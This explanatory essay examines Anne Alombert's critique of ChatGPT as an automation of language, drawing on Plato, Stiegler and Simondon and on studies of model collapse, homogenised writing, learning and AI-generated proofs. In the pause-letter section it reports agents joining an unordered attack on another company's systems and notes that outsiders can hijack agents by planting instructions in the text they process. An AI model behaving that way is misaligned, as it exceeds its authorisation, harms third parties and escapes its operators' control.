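# Anne Alombert's critique of ChatGPT and generative AI as the automation of language

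## Why does Anne Alombert call ChatGPT an automation of language and not an intelligence?

Anne Alombert, a French philosopher of technology, has argued since 2023 that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a machine for the industrial production of text. In her view, people who call it an intelligence misunderstand both what it does and who is responsible for it. She argues that such programs automate language because they take over self-expression, as earlier machines took over manual work. She expects this to change how people think and the culture they share, and she regards the debate over whether machines can think as a distraction from these changes.

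Alombert teaches philosophy at Université Paris 8 and, according to her university page, sat from 2021 to 2025 on the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital policy. According to her CV (Alombert, 2024), she wrote her doctoral thesis on Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon, two French philosophers who wrote about humans and technology in the 1960s. Her main influence is Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), in whose research programme she worked from 2016 to 2020. Much of her vocabulary comes from Stiegler, who held that people think with and through their tools, so new tools lead to new habits of mind.

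Alombert began publishing on ChatGPT a few months after its release. According to France's pilot committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN (2023), ChatGPT entered offices and homes in November 2022, the university Sciences Po forbade its students to use it in January 2023, and in March some of the best-known founders of such systems asked for a pause in their development. In April Alombert published *Comment penser ChatGPT ?* ("How should we think about ChatGPT?") for the Conseil national du numérique and an op-ed on manipulation in the newspaper L'Humanité. That month she also published an article on the dangers of "computational automata" in the online magazine Le Vent Se Lève and *ChatGPT : intelligence ou bêtise artificielle ?* in the magazine Chut. A second op-ed in L'Humanité, in June, stated her thesis in its title, *Il n'y a pas d'intelligence artificielle* ("There is no artificial intelligence").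 In it she proposed calling these systems digital automata, a name that attributes no mind to them.

The academic versions came next. *Panser la bêtise artificielle* appeared in the journal Appareil in 2023; its title puns on *penser* (to think) and *panser* (to dress a wound). In 2024 Alombert wrote about democracy and AI for the online daily AOC and about automation and the loss of knowledge for the journal Philosophy Today. That December she published *La face cachée de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The hidden face of artificial intelligence") in the review Les Temps qui restent. A book, *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity"), followed in 2025. *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025), from February of that year, lays out the argument from its first premise to its political conclusion. She had stated its core by May 2024, in an abstract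 for Université Paris 8's conference *Critique de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), where she wrote that the world faces a new stage in the industrialisation of writing, not an "algorithmic consciousness".

### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Under the older "symbolic" approach to AI, according to a book review in La Vie des idées (2026), engineers translated a solution that people had already worked out into formal rules, and each step of the program corresponded to an instruction. Engineers don't write such rules for a language model. They start with a mathematical function that contains billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random, and feed it text with the continuation hidden.

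The function returns a list of probabilities for the next word. Slides from ANF-TDM-IA 2025 (2025), a French course on text mining and AI, give the example "La capitale de la France est …", with probabilities of 98% for "Paris", 1.5% for "Berlin" and 0.2% for "chat" (cat). During training, a procedure compares this list with the word that followed in the text and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the function gave that word. The penalty is about 0.02 if the word was "Paris" and about 6.2 if it was "chat". The procedure then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text. After an enormous number of corrections, the function gives high probabilities to continuations that fit the grammar, subject and tone, because all of these help predict the next word.

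The program produces text by running the function in a loop, which *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage* (Delahaye, 2024) describes as adding one word after another. It computes the probabilities, picks one of the likelier words, appends it, and starts again with the longer text. The units it adds are often fragments of words, which engineers call tokens. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers.

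At this stage, a model only continues the text it receives. Companies therefore train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and tasks whose results a computer can check. The model still runs the same loop, but its probabilities now depend on what the trainers rewarded as well as on what people once wrote. Alombert likens the whole process to autocomplete in a phone's messages. The comparison fits the loop but omits the further training, which matters for her claim that such programs remove everything new or unusual.

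### Plato's story and the three dangers

Alombert holds that digital technology is the latest writing system after the alphabet and print, and that it differs from them because machines do the writing and reading. Language models extend this to ordinary words, producing them in industrial quantities by statistical calculation. They automate mental activity, whereas earlier industrial machines automated gestures.

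Alombert takes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the anthropologist Jack Goody the idea that language and writing reshape the thinking of those who use them. She therefore doesn't see writing systems as just carrying messages that already exist. People also need expression both to think for themselves and to connect with others through a common culture. She concludes that if a machine automates expression, we should ask how this affects minds and societies, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the machine thinks.

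She turns to Plato for guidance on that question. Near the end of the dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells an Egyptian story in which the god Theuth, who invented calculation, geometry and astronomy, presents another of his inventions, writing, to King Thamous as a remedy for memory and learning. A written text lasts, whereas living memory is inexact and dies with its owner. The king objects that people who can rely on written marks will stop exercising their own memory and will repeat what they have not understood.

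The Greek word for what Theuth offers is *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Derrida built his commentary on the dialogue around this double meaning and proposed "drug" as a translation. Alombert (2025) uses the same word in *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »* when she writes about dependence on ChatGPT. Stiegler applied the idea to technique in general. On this view, a tool never simply augments a human ability, because people get less practice at what it does for them. But a *pharmakon* is also a remedy, and Alombert does not want to give up digital technology. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), she explains that her book dwells on the poison to counter the promotional talk, and she blames the present toxicity on the companies' business model.

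Stiegler calls the harm proletarianisation. In Marx's account of the factory, the craftsman's skill passes into the machine, and the worker who tends the machine no longer has it. Stiegler extends this idea to anyone who loses a skill or knowledge by handing it to a machine, so a well-paid manager can be proletarianised just as a weaver was. Owning property, which for Marx decides who is a proletarian, matters less in his account. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler dates a new stage of the process to the spread of the web from 1993 and calls its outcome "systemic stupidity". He thinks people can make up for the loss if they use the time they save to develop new knowledge.

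Alombert's term "artificial stupidity" comes from that phrase. In the 2024 abstract she wrote that statistical calculation could replace each person's own way of interpreting, and that artificial stupidity might then become general. In the 2026 conversation she defined the term as a collective loss of meaning, with so many bland texts and images that they drown out whatever is worth reading. She does not mean that the machines are stupid.

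From Thamous's reply, and from Plato's quarrel with the sophists, she draws three dangers and finds each of them again in ChatGPT:

- **Lost ability.** The Greeks risked losing their memory by handing it to written texts. Users of ChatGPT hand over expression itself, which exercises memory, because people speak from what they have lived through, and imagination, because they have to picture someone to address. Alombert told Le Monde (2025) that the chatbot supplies ready-made thought and that its user decides nothing.
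- **Cultural sterility.** People who recall something for themselves also reinterpret it, and through such reinterpretations a culture changes. Mechanical repetition stops this. Alombert thinks that calculation on the averages of past texts does the same.
- **Manipulation.** Plato's sophists recited persuasive speeches that they had neither written nor understood, and sold them. A chatbot's sentences are likewise well formed and, she argues, produced without any regard for truth, and anyone who wants to spread falsehoods can order them in bulk.

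Thamous mentions only lost memory and people who seem wiser than they are. The rest of the dialogue gives Alombert some support for the other two dangers, since rhetoric is one of its main subjects and Socrates compares living speech to a seed that takes root in other minds. But the theory of how cultures evolve comes more from her and Stiegler than from Plato.

The story in the *Phaedrus* is also an awkward precedent for Alombert, because writing did not ruin the Greeks and Plato himself wrote. In the 2024 abstract, she credits alphabetic writing with making possible the reasoned debate on which philosophy and democracy depend. Her case therefore has to rest on how ChatGPT differs from writing, which is that it composes text rather than preserving what a person composed. That difference is real and makes the old worry worth raising again, but only studies of people who write with these programs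 can settle whether the harm occurs.

### The case against the word "intelligence"

Alombert opens the 2025 essay with the terms "smartphones", "smart cities", "machine learning" and "conversational agents", which all credit devices with capacities that people used to reserve for persons. Simondon had criticised this habit in *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (1958) as a "mythical representation of the robot". People imagine the machine as a double of man, with a soul and a life of its own, and forget that they designed, built and use it. He also noticed that the same culture contradicts itself by treating machines as useful lumps of matter while fearing them as robots with hostile intentions.

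In a 1980 lecture, Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, argued that this habit serves the people who make decisions. Phrases such as "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence" grew out of models that scientists legitimately used as aids to research. Advertisers then picked up the phrases, and the models became propaganda that hides "the presence of deciders behind the anonymity of the machine". When a bank says that "the AI" turned down a loan, for example, it hides the people responsible for the decision. This is the most durable part of Alombert's case, because it concerns the phrase's effect on public life and would hold even if the machines were intelligent.

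Alombert also makes arguments about the machines themselves, which are more open to objection. One concerns the division between software and hardware. The same program can run on many different machines, and Alombert sees in this an old metaphysical belief that meaning exists independently of the material that carries it. She calls this belief logocentrism, after Derrida. If it is extended to minds, thought becomes a kind of program that engineers could move from a living body to an electronic device. She returned to the point in a chapter of the volume that EUR ArTeC (2026) announced in January 2026. But showing where a belief comes from does not refute it. Many philosophers of mind defend functionalism, the view that thinking depends on organisation and not on material, and she would have to answer each of their reasons for it.

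Alombert takes a more concrete argument from Simondon. A calculator and a person can reach the same sum by different operations, and the calculator does not even use the same system of numerals, so identical results do not prove identical operations. In the 2026 conversation she used this argument against the usual reading of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. She points out that the machine in that game takes the part of a man who pretends to be a woman, and she concludes that Turing was forecasting machines that deceive. Her reading is ingenious, but Turing also spent a good part of the article answering objections to thinking machines, which suggests that he did want to defend the idea.

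Her boldest claim in that conversation is that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. This goes too far, because anyone competent can check whether a program has translated a letter or solved an equation correctly, whereas nobody knows what it would mean for a chair to sit. As early as June 2023, the magazine Nota (2023), reporting the views of François Fleuret, who heads a machine-learning group at the University of Geneva, described a program that imitates the statistics of word sequences and yet seems able to reason, with abilities far beyond anything it was taught. Simondon's calculator shows that such a program works differently from a person, but a calculator still adds.

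Alombert's thesis also depends on ChatGPT being able to write. People hand their writing to it because it does the job well enough, and if it did not, there would be no automation to worry about. Her argument establishes only that performing a task well does not by itself show that the machine experiences, intends or means anything.

In the 2026 conversation, Alombert holds that intelligence has always been artificial, "from cut flints to ChatGPT", because people have never thought without tools. She rejects the idea that human and machine intelligence are separate and in competition. She suspects that this idea encourages a view of people as calculating machines, whom employers can program like computers or replace.

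### The pause letter

The best-known version of that contest is the "technological singularity", when a machine superintelligence would overtake human abilities. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted it, but Alombert treats it as the mythology of Silicon Valley. In her 2025 book, she warns instead of the disappearance of "idiomatic singularities", the ways of speaking that belong to particular people and places.

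She finds the same mythology in the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and many researchers called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. The signatories wrote of "digital minds", which Alombert read as fear of a machine consciousness that would threaten humanity. The French essayist Koenig also thought the signatories' main fear was an AI with some form of consciousness that would break free of its creators. Alombert does not deny that the new systems carry risks, but she argues that the signatories posed the problem wrongly by looking ahead to an artificial mind while an industrial revolution in language was under way.

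Alombert is right to criticize the loose phrase "digital minds", but the signatories' worry doesn't depend on it. Their stated reason was that nobody, including the makers, could understand, predict or reliably control such systems, and a program can escape control without being conscious. They also asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, which is close to Alombert's own fear of manipulation.

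Later events have borne out the concern about control. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by operating software, had joined an attack nobody had ordered on another company's systems. Describing this in Alombert's preferred terms, as the behaviour of digital automata, does not make it less dangerous.

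Alombert has a reply, which comes from Canguilhem. Nobody ordered the attack, but people decided to build the agents, connect them to networks and run them, and saying that a machine "went rogue" makes it easier for those people to avoid responsibility. Her remarks in the 2026 conversation are consistent with this reply. She observes that drug companies study side effects before they sell a product widely, and asks why digital companies do not have to. She also opposes the pursuit of general AI as economically, ecologically and socially unsustainable, and mentions that outsiders can hijack agents by planting instructions in the text that the agents process.

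This reply is sound on responsibility, but it gives up part of the original complaint. If companies ought to study their systems before releasing them, then the signatories who wanted time to do so were at least partly right about the problem. When the conversation turned to "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on intended goals and values, Alombert objected that society has not agreed on the values, and that a chatbot may conform perfectly to its maker's idea of morality and still be unsuitable for teenagers. She takes for granted that companies can get their machines to do what they want. But the agents of 2026 did things that even their makers had not wanted, and a democratic decision about what such machines are for would not solve that problem.

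## Do language models produce only probable text, without meaning or novelty?

Alombert compares chatbots to Plato's sophists, who could argue a thesis as readily as its opposite, because she thinks generated text has no relation to truth. She calls such text "informational commodities", a phrase from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. People normally turn a statement into knowledge by interpreting the facts, checking the claim and debating it with others until they are willing to vouch for it. A language model calculates a likely sequence of words without doing any of this, so it can present an invented reference in the same confident prose as a real one.

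In the conversation she published with colleagues in 2026, Alombert mentions a large machine-learning conference whose organisers received more papers than they could read and used AI programs to review them. Some researchers got back reviews that quoted passages their papers did not contain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied a leading 2026 conference where an earlier analysis had found that AI programs wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. The generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear or significant. This supports Alombert's worry about certification, because the reviews applied a different standard even when they contained no false statements.

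The claim that language models have "no relation to truth" is too strong. A model trained only to predict text has a weak link to the facts, because people usually write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" because it's true. Further training on tasks with checkable answers strengthens that link, and the sophists had no equivalent training. The comparison with the sophists works better as a point about responsibility. A historian can lose their reputation for misquoting a document, but nobody has vouched for a chatbot's sentence until its user does.

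### The dispute over meaning

It is harder to say whether such a sentence can mean anything. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo argues more fully than Alombert that it cannot, in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*. He wrote the text for *Penser l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), which Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux edited. People wrote the sentences in a model's training data, each in a particular situation and for a reason. The mathematics leaves out the situations and treats the sentences as interchangeable points in a network, joined by probabilities. A search for the best-connected paths, with some randomness added, then produces patterns nobody could have predicted.

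Longo compares these patterns to hurricanes and clouds. Their shapes are always new, but nobody calls them creative, and a person who sees an elephant in a cloud has imagined it. On this view, generated text makes sense because people wrote the original sentences and other people read the result. For Longo, meaning begins with a living body that moves through space and has something at stake, like a jazz singer who risks a new variation on a standard in front of an audience.

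Lakel (2025), in *Ne dites plus LLM*, takes nearly the opposite view. He wants to rename the programs "large discourse models" because they learn not only which words go together but also genres, social norms and the positions from which people speak. He places them in a tradition that includes the linguist Zellig Harris, who in the 1950s described language by recording where words occur, without consulting speakers' intuitions. A model can follow the conventions of a genre although no engineer programmed them, and Lakel suggests that such conventions may have been statistical regularities all along. He accepts that the programs have no direct experience of the world. Thibaut Giraud, in the book that La Vie des idées reviewed, writes more bluntly that humans have lost their monopoly on language.

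Some researchers look for this structure inside the models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons (small computing units) in one open language model have one main job each, if positive and negative signals are counted separately. The standard view had been that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

A language model gives sensible probabilities to continuations of sentences that nobody has ever written. It could hardly do this without having learned something general about how people write and what they write about, so Lakel is right that the structure is real. Longo misses this when he describes a model as a set of probabilities for sequences that already exist in a body of text. Whether the structure amounts to meaning depends on what one requires of meaning. If meaning requires a body with something at stake, as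 Longo holds, then no text that a program produces could ever have it. That position is coherent, but we can't infer from it what programs will be unable to write.

### Does calculation remove rare words?

In the 2025 essay, Alombert argues that algorithms always predict what is most likely, and that they "systematically" eliminate singular or improbable expressions because the data contain too few of them. In the 2026 conversation, she gives an everyday example. One can predict that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, but not that one particular man will stay at home, and perhaps change his life, because he had a nightmare or can no longer stand his boss. She also thinks the prediction helps make itself true, because people tend to accept automatic suggestions.

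An example with invented numbers shows where this is right. Suppose a model has to continue "Time is a …" and gives "river" a probability of 0.50, "thief" 0.30, "weaver" 0.15 and "landlord" 0.05. If the program always takes the most likely word, it will never write "landlord". If it uses sampling, which means drawing a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will write "landlord" one time in twenty.

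Companies and users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.365, so the chance of "landlord" falls to 0.0025/0.365, or about 0.7%. At temperature 2 the program takes square roots instead, and the chance rises to about 12%.

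| Setting | river | thief | weaver | landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |

Many programs also discard unlikely words before drawing one. One common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only as many of the most likely words as it takes for their combined probability to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the program drops "landlord", because "river", "thief" and "weaver" together reach 0.95. Alombert's sentence is literally true of sampling with this setting, but it is false of plain sampling.

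The probabilities also change with the context. If the user asks for a metaphor from a tenant who is behind with the rent, "landlord" may become the most probable word. A model calculates new probabilities for each context and uses them to draw one word, such as "river" or "landlord", so "average" is the wrong word for what it produces.

However, the temperature setting does not prove that models can produce something new. In *Machines à écrire*, Gefen (2024) asked the early model GPT-3 what literature is. At a low temperature, he got a repetitive exchange about art as something people share, and at a higher one, a strange scene in which a man clutches his chair and talks about survival. Gefen remarks that originality might be just an adjustable parameter. Longo objects that companies added the randomness to create an illusion of creativity, and he has a point, since a rare word chosen at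 random does not reflect anyone's memory or style. The arithmetic shows only that the method does not necessarily eliminate rare wording. How much of it disappears in practice depends on training and settings, and researchers have to measure it.

### How alike the texts are

The best-known measurement comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to each of more than 70 models, 50 times per request, at temperature 1 and with a top-p threshold of 0.9. They used another program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For 79% of the sets of 50 answers that one model gave to one request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar,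 with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the team raised the temperature to 2 and used a different rule for cutting unlikely words, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with too low a baseline, the scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and they score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Against this higher baseline, much of the effect disappears, but the original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

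Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Neither team measured how often people would do the same when given that request, so the result doesn't show that the models are more clichéd than people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas hardly changed.

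For Alombert's argument, the effect of these programs on people who write with them matters more than how the programs compare with one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers at a computing conference, sums up several earlier experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from a model produced better stories, but ones that resembled one another more. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, although each person felt more productive. Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a model that only predicted text, or with one that engineers had trained further on human feedback, and they reported a loss of variety with the further-trained model. That fits the idea that the further training reduces variety, rather than prediction as such.

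Abdulhai and colleagues come closest to addressing Alombert's concern with singular expression. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side, and heavy users were more likely to say that the text was less creative and not in their own voice. Taking no side is unlike sophistry, since a sophist argues for a position. But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

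Their other experiment avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each and the student's own revision. They then had three models revise the same drafts using those comments. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes in much the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had written that people are always looking for the "next thing" in technology, and that self-driving cars may sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. A model told to expand the essay changed the first remark to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement" and replaced the reference to the film with "futuristic fiction".

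Alombert describes this loss but wrongly attributes it to the averaging of past texts. If the models had been averaging, the revised essays should have moved towards the middle of the human ones. Instead, they moved to a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. The models have their own style, which companies could presumably change by training them differently.

### Training on generated text

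Alombert expects the uniformity to reinforce itself. In 2025 she wrote that generated text, which is cheap to produce, would soon dominate the internet, and that companies would then train new models on it. Those models would calculate probabilities from text that was already probable.

The "landlord" example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes 20 continuations by plain sampling, and engineers train its successor on those 20 alone. The chance that none of them contains "landlord" is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A successor that copies the frequencies would then give the word a probability of zero, and no later generation could bring it back. At temperature 0.5, the chance of losing the word in the first round is about 87%.

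Researchers call the result model collapse. Alombert cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the team kept 10% of the original text in the training data, quality fell only slightly.

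Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When they replaced the old data with generated data in each round, the models got steadily worse. When they added the generated data to the old, the models did not collapse. In a simplified mathematical version, the error grows without limit if the data is replaced, but adding to the data keeps it within about 1.64 times the error of the first model.

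Adding is closer to what happens on the internet, where old human texts remain when generated ones arrive. The stronger prediction, that models will degrade as generated text spreads, therefore looks unlikely as long as companies keep the human text. An archive of old writing keeps a model from forgetting, but it supplies nothing new. If people leave more of their writing to chatbots, there will be less new human text to learn from, and researchers already find it hard to identify. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect metaphors from people online, but dropped the metaphors as a baseline because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

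### New theorems

Alombert's boldest claim in the 2025 essay is that algorithmic automata do not generate novelty. Mathematics is a fair test of this claim because, in the 2026 conversation, she counts a new theorem among the singular events that move a culture forward, along with a new style of painting and a new philosophical concept.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reported that the company withdrew three over a sign error. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made no reported progress on most of them. But the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November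 2026) noted that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

The following month OpenAI published a generated proof about the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, with the best possible method, the number of steps grows as the size of the table to the power of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The result fits Alombert's definition of an invention as a departure from the norm and from majority opinion.

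Her claim is therefore false as it stands. A text built from probable steps need not reach a commonplace conclusion. If a continuation has only a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt, a program that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of producing it at least once. If the program can also check which attempt works, it can keep that one and discard the rest.

The evidence also counts against Longo's argument that every new proof in mathematics requires the invention of new concepts and structures. Programs produced new proofs in 2026, so either they invented such concepts and structures or new proofs do not require them. Longo also cites work claiming that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a statement and shows that it leads to an absurdity. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is of this kind, since it starts by assuming that a solution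 ruled out by the theorem exists. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a complete computer-checked version of this proof in 11 days, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The agents were following a human proof, so they did not discover it, but they did write a proof by contradiction.

Alombert and Longo have a good reply, which is that solving a problem differs from creating a style or an interpretation. Mathematicians had posed the problems, and everyone agreed beforehand on what would count as a solution. Longo's best example is perspective in Renaissance painting. Painters made lines converge on a distant point and so found a way to suggest the infinity of God. They were not answering a question that anyone had set, and no procedure could have been used to check whether their work was correct.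 They changed what people looked for in a picture, and later what geometers studied.

The measurements give this reply some support. In the same period that language models produced hundreds of mathematical results, 604 of the 750 metaphors they wrote about time used a river. When a computer can check the answer, engineers can reward a model for unusual reasoning that succeeds. In literature they rely mostly on human ratings, and raters may well prefer the kinds of writing they already know how to appreciate. But Alombert also writes that people sometimes need decades to understand and absorb something new. If so, a few years after ChatGPT's release is too soon to conclude that language models will never produce a new style.

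## Does handing writing to a machine weaken thinking and learning?

Alombert would object to people leaving their writing to a language model even if it wrote as well as a good novelist, because she worries about what happens to someone who stops writing. She raised this worry early, asking in the title of a July 2023 article, listed on Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert* page, whether we are dealing with artificial intelligence or with an "automation of thought".

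In the February 2025 essay, Alombert starts from the idea that people draw on memory and imagination whenever they express themselves, even to an imaginary reader, and that this gives them their own voice. Someone writing a condolence letter to a colleague's widow, for example, has to remember the colleague, choose which memory to tell, and imagine how the widow will read it. Nobody else has the same memories or would picture her in quite the same way.

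She then argues that people lose abilities they stop using. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a letter doesn't search their memory or picture the reader. If they do this every time, she expects them to get worse at both. She concludes that the loss is greater than the one King Thamous feared from writing, since a Greek who wrote down a speech still had to compose it.

Alombert's argument depends mostly on the claim that unused abilities weaken, and she gives little support for it. She cites Maryanne Wolf, an American researcher on reading and the brain, who holds that moving from print to screens changes how neurons connect. In the 2026 conversation with her and her colleagues, Alombert infers from this that some areas of the brain fall out of use and become hard to bring back. But all learning changes the connections between neurons, so a change isn't necessarily a loss. People also don't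 delegate all their writing. A landlord who has a chatbot write the reminders to his tenants may spend the hour he saves writing a letter to his sister.

Writing in *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique* in July 2025, Alombert also traces the worry to Immanuel Kant. In his 1784 essay on the Enlightenment, Kant urged people to dare to know, and mocked the man who has a book to understand for him and a doctor to choose his diet, and who need not think as long as he can pay. In Alombert's version, the man pays for a ChatGPT subscription. The reference was timely because the French government had just launched a plan called "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") to get more companies to adopt the technology. The comparison is apt, but it also limits her argument, because Kant wrote books, wanted people to read them, and objected only to readers who let a book replace their judgement.

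### Knowledge and schools

Alombert extends the argument from expression to knowledge. Her remark that ChatGPT supplies ready-made thought came from a comparison with search engines. Someone who uses a search engine to look up the causes of a war has to choose search terms, judge which sites to trust, decide what to open next and remember what the last page said. Someone who asks a chatbot can skip this work and take the answer. Chatbots now often search the web and link to their sources, so users can still check them, but Alombert's worry still applies because users can get an answer without doing so.

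Alombert makes a similar point about debate. Other people disagree, lose patience or don't feel like listening, and someone who wants their company has to learn to deal with that. A chatbot is always available and requires nothing in return. In the 2026 conversation, she fears that people who take their questions about love, health or politics to a chatbot will meet fewer opposing views, and so get less practice at weighing them. This is plausible if the chatbot flatters its users, but less so if a user asks it to attack an argument, since it may then offer more opposition than the user's friends would.

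Alombert's interest in education predates ChatGPT. In *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)* (2022), she discusses the Conseil national du numérique's 2021 work, which included a study of how digital technologies change the way people share and practise knowledge. In September 2024 she published an article whose title called for taking phones out of classrooms, "but not without rethinking the function of school". She also wants pupils to understand the machines around them, both technically and politically. The title of a 2023 interview in the magazine En Question, *La culture numérique comme alternative aux idéologies de la Silicon Valley*, presents this kind of digital culture as an alternative to Silicon Valley's ideologies.

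Her most practical proposal, from the 2026 conversation, is that children should learn to write with a pencil, apply the rules of syntax and build an argument before they write instructions for a chatbot. In the same way, they should count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator. Henri Verdier, who took part in the conversation, compared her proposal to the French navy's practice of starting officers' training on a sailing ship.

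Alombert accepts some student use of the programs. When Verdier mentioned students who load a course into a model and have it coach them for the exam, she said teachers should encourage such active uses. She would also have teachers value original interpretations and group work over individual performance on standard exercises when they mark. She thinks students would then have less reason to turn to a chatbot, because nobody can automate what is singular and collective. That is too optimistic, since a student can give a chatbot a few personal memories and ask for an original interpretation, and a group can do the same together. A teacher who talks with students about their drafts would notice more, but few schools have much time for that.

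### What happens when the tool is gone

Alombert's argument leads to testable predictions. People should do better work while they have the tool and worse work once they lose it. The decline should be smaller if the tool makes them do part of the work themselves.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, though with mathematics and not writing. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and answered whatever they asked. A third had a version of the chatbot that was given the teachers' solutions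 and a list of common mistakes, and was told to give hints but not the answer.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only a textbook, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the hint group did about as well as the textbook group.

Alombert's argument predicts this pattern. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. The hints prevented this harm, but the pupils who got them learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite doing well in the practice sessions. The experiment took place in only one school, and the exams came straight after practice, so it did not test whether the difference lasted. GPT-4 also solved only about half of the problems correctly, which may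 have confused some pupils. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one possible cause of the harm but makes copying more tempting.

### The essay experiment

In the study Alombert cites most, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 adults from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no help. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and estimated how strongly different regions were exchanging signals. The estimated connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

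The quotation test fits Alombert's account of memory well, since people who had composed their own sentences could remember them. The brain recordings add less, because they show only that people who leave part of a task to a machine do less of it themselves, which nobody doubts. To show that an ability declines, researchers have to test people without the machine.

The researchers did this in a fourth session, for which only 18 people came back. Nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now wrote without it. Their brain connections were weaker than those of the unaided writers in their third session, and Kosmyna and colleagues called this shortfall "cognitive debt". But their connections were still stronger than those of the unaided writers in their first session. The nine were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the others had done so three times. The difference may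 therefore reflect only missed practice, so it does not show that the ChatGPT users had lost an ability.

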